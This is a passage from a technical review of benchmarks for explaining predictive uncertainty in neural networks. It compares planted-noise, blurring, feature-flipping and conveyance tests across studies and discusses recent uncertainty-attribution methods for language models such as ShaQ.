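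These averages cover every test input, including those with little uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues designed CLUE for roughly the most uncertain fifth of inputs. When a prediction is already confident, the nearest confident input is the original itself, so the changes CLUE shows are mostly errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction. When Iversen and colleagues averaged the importances over only the 200 most uncertain synthetic inputs, CLUE identified nearly all of the planted features, though it still gave more weight to irrelevant features than VFA did.

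They also added noise to the three features that each method ranked highest overall, and measured how much this lowered the correlation between the predicted variance and the model's errors. On the aircraft data, the correlation fell by 0.171 for VFA with SHAP and by 0.025 for CLUE. This comparison is reasonably fair, because the same noise is added to the same number of features for each method. Their comparison of stability is harder to interpret, because VFA's scores are in units of variance and CLUE's are in units of the features.

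Neither study converted attributions into counterfactuals. A tester could do so by replacing the top-ranked features from an entropy attribution with the values a generative model expects, as U-FIDO does, and then measure the remaining uncertainty with Antorán and colleagues' artificial source. With the same distance limit for this method and CLUE, that would test whether an attribution can lead to an input that really is less uncertain, which is what CLUE was built to find.

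## Why explanations of uncertainty have few agreed benchmarks

Researchers who propose a way to explain uncertainty usually choose their own test for it as well. Each of the main tests depends on a different assumption:

| Test | Used by | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Bley and colleagues | Removing a source of uncertainty lowers the uncertainty |
| Blurring | Perez and colleagues | Blurring removes misleading detail without making the image strange |
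| Planted noise | Iversen and colleagues | The network has learned which features control the noise |
| Shifted features | Watson and colleagues | A feature with altered values becomes the main source of uncertainty |
| Active feature selection | Watson and colleagues | The features that control the spread of the outcome are the ones most worth measuring |

In Watson and colleagues' shifted-feature test, the added noise rarely took a feature outside its range in the training data. They judged the result from a plot, without computing a score or comparing it with another method. Active feature selection helps people choose which missing values to collect when they can't collect them all. To test this, they deleted data at random and ranked ten features, five of which controlled the spread of the outcome. With half the values missing, a relevant feature ranked above an irrelevant one about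 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They didn't collect the recommended values, so we don't know how much doing so would have improved the predictions.

### The same test with different settings

Two studies can also use the same test in incompatible ways. Perez and colleagues warn that results from blurring tests depend heavily on blur strength. They chose the weakest blur that maximized the uncertainty of fully blurred images. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* instead uses the strength that minimizes the blurred image's uncertainty, chosen separately for each image.

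On handwritten digits, integrated gradients beat CLUE by 0.508 to 0.289 in the first study, but CLUE won by 0.874 to 0.725 in the second. The studies also used different networks, explained different kinds of uncertainty and measured the blurred 5% of the image differently, so we can't tell what reversed the result.

The second study included another test, which replaces a 10-by-10 patch of an image with the same patch from a training image. The tester then finds the 10-by-10 box with the highest average attribution and divides the area it shares with the patch by the area the two cover together. Two boxes placed at random would score about 0.09. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the two tests gave different rankings:

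| Method | Epistemic uncertainty removed by blurring 5% of pixels | Overlap with the foreign patch |
|---|---|---|
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.182 |
| The paper's own method | 0.848 | 0.353 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.827 | 0.171 |
| CLUE | 0.628 | 0.253 |

Integrated gradients did better than CLUE on the blurring test but worse at finding the patch, so whether an attribution method outperforms a counterfactual one depends on the test. Blur integrated gradients tracks how uncertainty changes as a blurred image becomes sharp, which may explain why it did so well on the blurring test. On photographs of house numbers, it was again the best of eight methods on that test, but only fifth at finding the patch.

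### The planted-noise benchmark

Iversen and colleagues make the noise depend on five chosen features, so they know which features an explanation of aleatoric uncertainty should name without having to remove anything. In the simple version, the standard deviation of the noise is the absolute sum of the five features. In the complex version, it also depends on their squares and products.

Iversen and colleagues score each method by its rank accuracy, the share of planted features in its top five, and by its mass accuracy:

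mass accuracy = importance given to planted features / total importance

The rank accuracies below are for simple and then complex noise. VFA is their own method, which explains a network's variance output:

| Method | Red wine | Aircraft control | Law students | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFA with SHAP | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.70 |
| VFA with integrated gradients | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.38 |
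| VFA with LRP | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.41 |
| Watson and colleagues' method | 0.41 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.49 |
| CLUE | 0.38 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.07 / 0.07 |
| Random ranking | 0.31 | 0.11 | – | 0.07 |

VFA with SHAP was best or tied for best everywhere. Watson and colleagues' method improved greatly under complex noise on the three real datasets, probably because Iversen and colleagues also made the training set 50 times larger for those runs, by copying each example and drawing new noise for every copy. On the synthetic data, where the amount of data stayed the same, complex noise made the method worse. The method also explained a different kind of model, built from decision trees, so the gap between its results and VFA's reflects differences in the models as well as in the explanations.

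High mass accuracy is harder to achieve. On the synthetic data with complex noise, VFA with SHAP ranked 70% of the planted features in its top five but gave them only 44% of the importance.

The ground truth is imperfect for individual inputs. It treats all five planted features as equally relevant to every input, although a feature may have a value at which it contributes almost nothing to the noise. An attribution that correctly ranks that feature low then gets a lower score. In the real datasets, some original features may also affect the noise, but naming one of them counts as a mistake.

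Iversen and colleagues built a similar test for images, called MNIST+U. Each image contains a white digit, which sets the average of the outcome, and a grey digit, which sets its standard deviation. An explanation of uncertainty should highlight the grey digit. VFA with LRP did this best, while VFA with integrated gradients gave similar importance to both digits, even though it did well on tabular data. A ranking of methods on tabular data may therefore not hold for images.

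### Five properties and eight metrics

In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues made the broadest attempt at a common framework. They took four properties from Co-12, the list of twelve properties of good explanations, and added their own, conveyance, which measures whether a known increase in uncertainty appears in the attribution of the right feature. They left out the other eight properties because these need users or a specific application, or are hard to define for uncertainty.

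All the explanations come from the diagonal version of Bley and colleagues' method, which scores a feature by how much its importance varies across an ensemble. Instead of training many networks, Schiller and colleagues ran one network repeatedly with random units switched off (dropout) or random weights switched off (dropconnect). They used a wine-quality dataset with 11 features and the MNIST digits, with 100 test inputs in each of five splits. The results for wine with dropout were:

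| Property | Metric | LRP | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Feature flipping (low is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Consistency | Repeatability, cosine (high) | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Consistency | Repeatability, rank correlation (high) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Continuity | Relative input stability (low) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
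| Compactness | Complexity (low) | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Conveyance | Relative rank improvement (high) | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance | Uncertainty conveyance similarity, cosine (high) | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Conveyance | Uncertainty conveyance similarity, rank correlation (high) | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

SHAP and LIME serve as a check on the metrics, because a good metric should score them worse than the other three methods. Both rely on random sampling here, so their importances vary between runs even if the ensemble members agree. Bley and colleagues' formula then includes some of this sampling error in the uncertainty.

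#### Stable numbers with an unstable ranking

Relative input stability fails this check for SHAP. It measures the largest relative change in the attribution per unit of relative change in the input, among small input changes that leave the uncertainty almost the same. SHAP had the best score, 4.5, even though its feature ranking was almost unrelated from one random seed to the next (0.005).

The complexity scores suggest an explanation. SHAP scored 2.378, close to the maximum of 2.398 (ln 11), so it gave the 11 features nearly equal importance. Nearly equal values change little relative to their size, even if their order is random. For example, the attributions (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −0.5. This also explains how SHAP's repeatability could be 0.964 by one measure and almost zero by the other.

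#### Feature flipping

Flipping replaces features in order of importance and measures the area under the uncertainty curve. With dropout, all five methods scored above 1 on the wine dataset. If the curve starts at 1, then replacing the supposed sources of uncertainty raised the uncertainty on average.

Bley and colleagues had reported 0.489 for LRP with dropout on wine data. Their network was much larger, and they tested only the 100 most uncertain inputs, whereas Schiller and colleagues chose inputs at random. Almost any change to such an uncertain input is likely to make it more ordinary and lower its uncertainty, so testing only these inputs may make every method look better.

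#### Relative rank improvement

For this metric, the tester makes one feature extreme by setting it to its average plus four standard deviations. Its rank should then improve:

relative rank improvement = (old rank − new rank) / old rank

A feature that rises from 4th to 1st scores 0.75, while one that falls from 1st to 4th scores −3. This asymmetry makes the averages hard to interpret. Suppose a tester changes each of 11 features in turn. The average is only 0.73 if the changed feature always moves to first place, −0.65 if the new order is random, and −2.02 if the changed feature always moves to last place.

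By this measure, LRP, integrated gradients and input × gradient are almost perfect, and SHAP is close to random. LIME's −2.012 is close to the worst possible score, so the changed feature must have dropped to the bottom nearly every time. Sampling noise alone wouldn't cause that, which suggests a systematic problem in how LIME interacts with this test.

Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of random patches in MNIST images, and every method had a negative score, from −0.144 to −0.440. They take this to mean that the changed pixels lost importance, and suspect that either the attributions or the way of changing images was at fault. But a negative average doesn't show that most of the changed pixels fell in rank, because a single pixel that falls from 1st to 10th scores −9, which outweighs nine pixels that rise from 700th to 10th.

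#### Uncertainty conveyance similarity

The other conveyance metric compares the attribution with a formula for what it should be. Dropout switches off each unit j of the network with probability p. If the unit's activation is aⱼ, and Jᵢⱼ is how much the importance of feature i changes per unit of activation, then

expected score of feature i = p · (1 − p) · sum over j of (Jᵢⱼ · aⱼ)²

The metric is the cosine similarity or rank correlation between these expected scores and the actual ones. The formula assumes that importances change linearly with activations, so a low score can mean that this assumption failed. With dropconnect on the wine dataset, LRP, integrated gradients and input × gradient all scored at least 0.976. But computing limits restricted dropconnect to the final layer, where the output depends linearly on the weights and the formula should be almost exact. The metric also compares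 two calculations of the same quantity, so it can't show whether that quantity identifies the real source of the uncertainty.

Across wine inputs, the correlation between the two conveyance metrics was between −0.106 and 0.087 for every method, and it was also close to zero on MNIST. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture different aspects of conveyance. This is plausible because one metric changes the input and the other uses the network's internal calculation. However, the best three methods on wine had rank improvements so close to the maximum that they could vary little, which also keeps correlations low. Those three methods still ranked above SHAP and LIME on both metrics.

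Schiller and colleagues also checked the reliability of the metrics. In the flipping test, different explanation methods mostly did well or badly on the same inputs in the wine dataset, with an average correlation of 0.821, but on MNIST the average correlation was 0.036. Conveyance similarity ranked the methods in much the same order from input to input on both datasets. Partly for this reason, Schiller and colleagues recommend it for comparing methods, though it works only for attributions built from an ensemble using Bley and colleagues' approach.

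### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of these differences would disappear if everyone used the same settings. Others follow from what uncertainty is.

A tester can add aleatoric uncertainty to the data. Epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, and two networks trained on the same data can have different gaps in what they learned, so the data alone can't provide a ground truth for explaining it. Bley and colleagues created a partial one by training networks to classify faces as male or female without any pictures of people in hats, then adding those pictures later. They examined the 100 test images on which the extra training reduced uncertainty the most. The attributions focused on the hats before the extra training and much less afterwards, and the same test with eyeglasses gave similar results. But a hat also hides hair, and if that was why a network was uncertain, an attribution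 that correctly showed this would fail the test. Bley and colleagues tested only their own method, so the test hasn't yet been used to compare methods.

Estimates of uncertainty also differ, and an explanation can be faithful to a bad estimate. On kin8nm, a robot-arm dataset, sampled Shapley values ranked first of nine methods in Bley and colleagues' flipping test when the uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble, but seventh when they came from dropout. In Schiller and colleagues' wine test, changing from dropout to dropconnect improved the flipping scores of the best three methods by about 0.22, while those methods differed from one another by only 0.01. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the usual split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also open to dispute, so two testers who both claim to explain epistemic uncertainty may be explaining different quantities.

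A test can also fail because there is little uncertainty to explain. When Iversen and colleagues added noise to each method's top three features on the original red-wine data, the correlation between the predicted variance and the model's errors changed by no more than 0.004 for any method. They attribute this to the dataset's small size, which makes uncertainty harder to learn.

It is also hard to decide what people should expect an explanation of uncertainty to show. Brown and Talbert (2022) assumed that features that cause uncertainty should count against the prediction. Schiller and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model predicts house prices mainly from size. For an exceptionally large house, size is the main reason for both the high predicted price and the doubt about it. The synthetic planted-noise data avoid this problem by using separate features for the average and the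 noise. This makes the correct explanation unambiguous, but it excludes cases like the house, where the same feature affects both.

Removing a feature is a poor way to test whether it contributes to a model's uncertainty, because the altered input may be unlike the network's training data, which adds uncertainty. Blurring can also raise aleatoric uncertainty by hiding useful detail, so *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* uses it only for epistemic uncertainty.

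Schiller and colleagues' framework can't evaluate counterfactuals, because all eight of its metrics require a list of importance scores. Counterfactuals that explain uncertainty are also harder to test than those that explain decisions. A decision either changes or doesn't, but uncertainty falls by degrees, so a tester has to decide how low it must go. Stefanowski writes that even ordinary counterfactuals have no clear guidelines for single measures beyond validity, the test of whether the decision changes, so counterfactuals of uncertainty lack the one measure on which people mostly agree.

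### What a common test would need

A simple example from Watson and colleagues shows how a shared test could work. The outcome has average X and standard deviation Z, both drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The true variance is Z², so Z is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

At the input X = 0.9 and Z = 0.9, the variance is 0.81. The average variance over the data is 1/3, so SHAP should give Z an importance of 0.48 and X an importance of 0. If a counterfactual may change the features by 0.4 in total, the best one lowers Z to 0.5, which reduces the variance to 0.25.

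An attribution can lose marks for correctly describing a network's mistake. Suppose the network has instead learned the variance as 0.8·Z² + 0.2·X. Its estimate for this input is 0.83, which looks accurate. A perfect attribution of that estimate gives 0.38 to Z and 0.08 to X, so Z, the planted feature, gets only 83% of the importance. The best counterfactual still changes only Z and scores 100%. A fair benchmark would therefore report how well the network learned the variance and what a perfect attribution of its estimate would score.

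Comparing changed inputs puts both kinds of explanation on one scale, provided that they have the same budget for changing the inputs, here 0.4. One rule for converting the attribution into changed inputs is to use the whole 0.4 to move the top feature towards its average. This gives Z = 0.5, the same as the counterfactual, and removes 69% of the true variance. Another rule divides the 0.4 among the features in proportion to their importances, which gives Z = 0.57 and X = 0.83 and removes only 60%. Because the same attribution gives different results under different rules, a benchmark should report results for more than one rule.

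The tester should use the true variance here instead of the network's estimate, as Antorán and colleagues did in their test with an artificial source of data.

**Confident inputs.** If Z is 0.2, the variance is 0.04, and SHAP gives Z a score of −0.29 because its low value reduces the uncertainty. Moving Z to its average would raise the variance to 0.25. A removal test that considers only the size of the score, not its sign, would count this as a failure, although the attribution is correct. A counterfactual search has little uncertainty left to reduce. It therefore makes sense to convert only features with positive scores and to test explanations of confidence separately.

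Testing explanations of epistemic uncertainty needs a different design. A tester could leave out every training example with X above 0.8 and then explain the ensemble's disagreement at X = 0.9. The attribution should identify X, and the counterfactual should lower X to 0.8 or below. The tester can check this without relying on the network. But because the average outcome equals X, the ensemble's members might all extrapolate correctly and agree. The tester would therefore first have to confirm that they disagree and that adding the missing examples reduces the disagreement.

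The test would still leave a choice between removing more uncertainty and staying closer to the original. Stefanowski describes postponing that choice by discarding only the explanations that another one beats overall and letting people choose among the rest. For uncertainty, this would mean plotting variance removed against distance moved instead of combining them into one score.

### Recent tests on language models

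Work on language models since March 2026 has added more tests instead of settling on one. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explains models that can give probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them. If a model gives 0.1 to answer B, 0.1 to C and 0.8 to "B or C", the probability of C lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The width of this range, 0.8, represents epistemic uncertainty, which the paper's method attributes to the words or word pieces of the question.

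They tested the method on 100 medical questions for each of two models by replacing highly ranked words with zeros inside the network. This changed the width more than zeroing random words did. But random words are a weak baseline, and the test counts both increases and decreases in width, so it doesn't show that the highly ranked words caused the uncertainty.

Achara and colleagues also found that the width can change for reasons unrelated to the answer. Suppose the model's raw values are 0.6 for "B or C" and 0.6 for A. They add up to more than 1, so the model rescales them, which makes the width for C 0.5. If the value for A alone rises to 0.9, rescaling lowers the width for C to 0.4. An attribution for the width of C may then correctly name words that concern only A. In controlled examples, they found that a ranking can be stable while the importance values behind it are wrong, an error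 that repeatability scores would not detect.

*U-Space* (2026) cites evidence that the length of a written answer can affect both its uncertainty score and the judgement of whether it is correct. An uncertainty measure can then look good simply because it tracks length, so the paper reports results with and without a control for length.

Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, come closest to combining the two kinds of explanation. One of their examples asks whether a man in a suit who walked into "the bank" went there to deposit something. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a riverbank. Instead of deleting an ambiguous phrase, their method, ShaQ, clarifies it:

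1. One language model finds the ambiguous phrases, and another writes possible clarifications of each.
2. A third answers the question several times under every combination of clarifications.
3. A fourth groups answers that mean the same thing, so that the method can calculate their entropy.
4. Each phrase gets a Shapley value, with the average fall in entropy from clarifying a set of phrases as the payoff.

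ShaQ's importance scores for the phrases add up to the total uncertainty that the ambiguity causes. In its calculation, clarifying another phrase never raises the average entropy, so no phrase gets a negative score. Each clarified question is also a changed input, much like a counterfactual, and it avoids the strange sentences that deleting words can produce.

But ShaQ writes the clarifications of each phrase independently, so it also gives weight to combinations that don't fit together, such as a bank robber on a riverbank. Lee and colleagues report the best results so far at detecting ambiguity on two benchmarks, AmbigQA and AmbiEnt. But deciding whether a whole question is ambiguous requires only the total, so these results don't show that ShaQ divides the total correctly among the phrases. Their third test, on medical conversations, comes closer to testing this because it looks at which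 of a patient's statements need clarifying.
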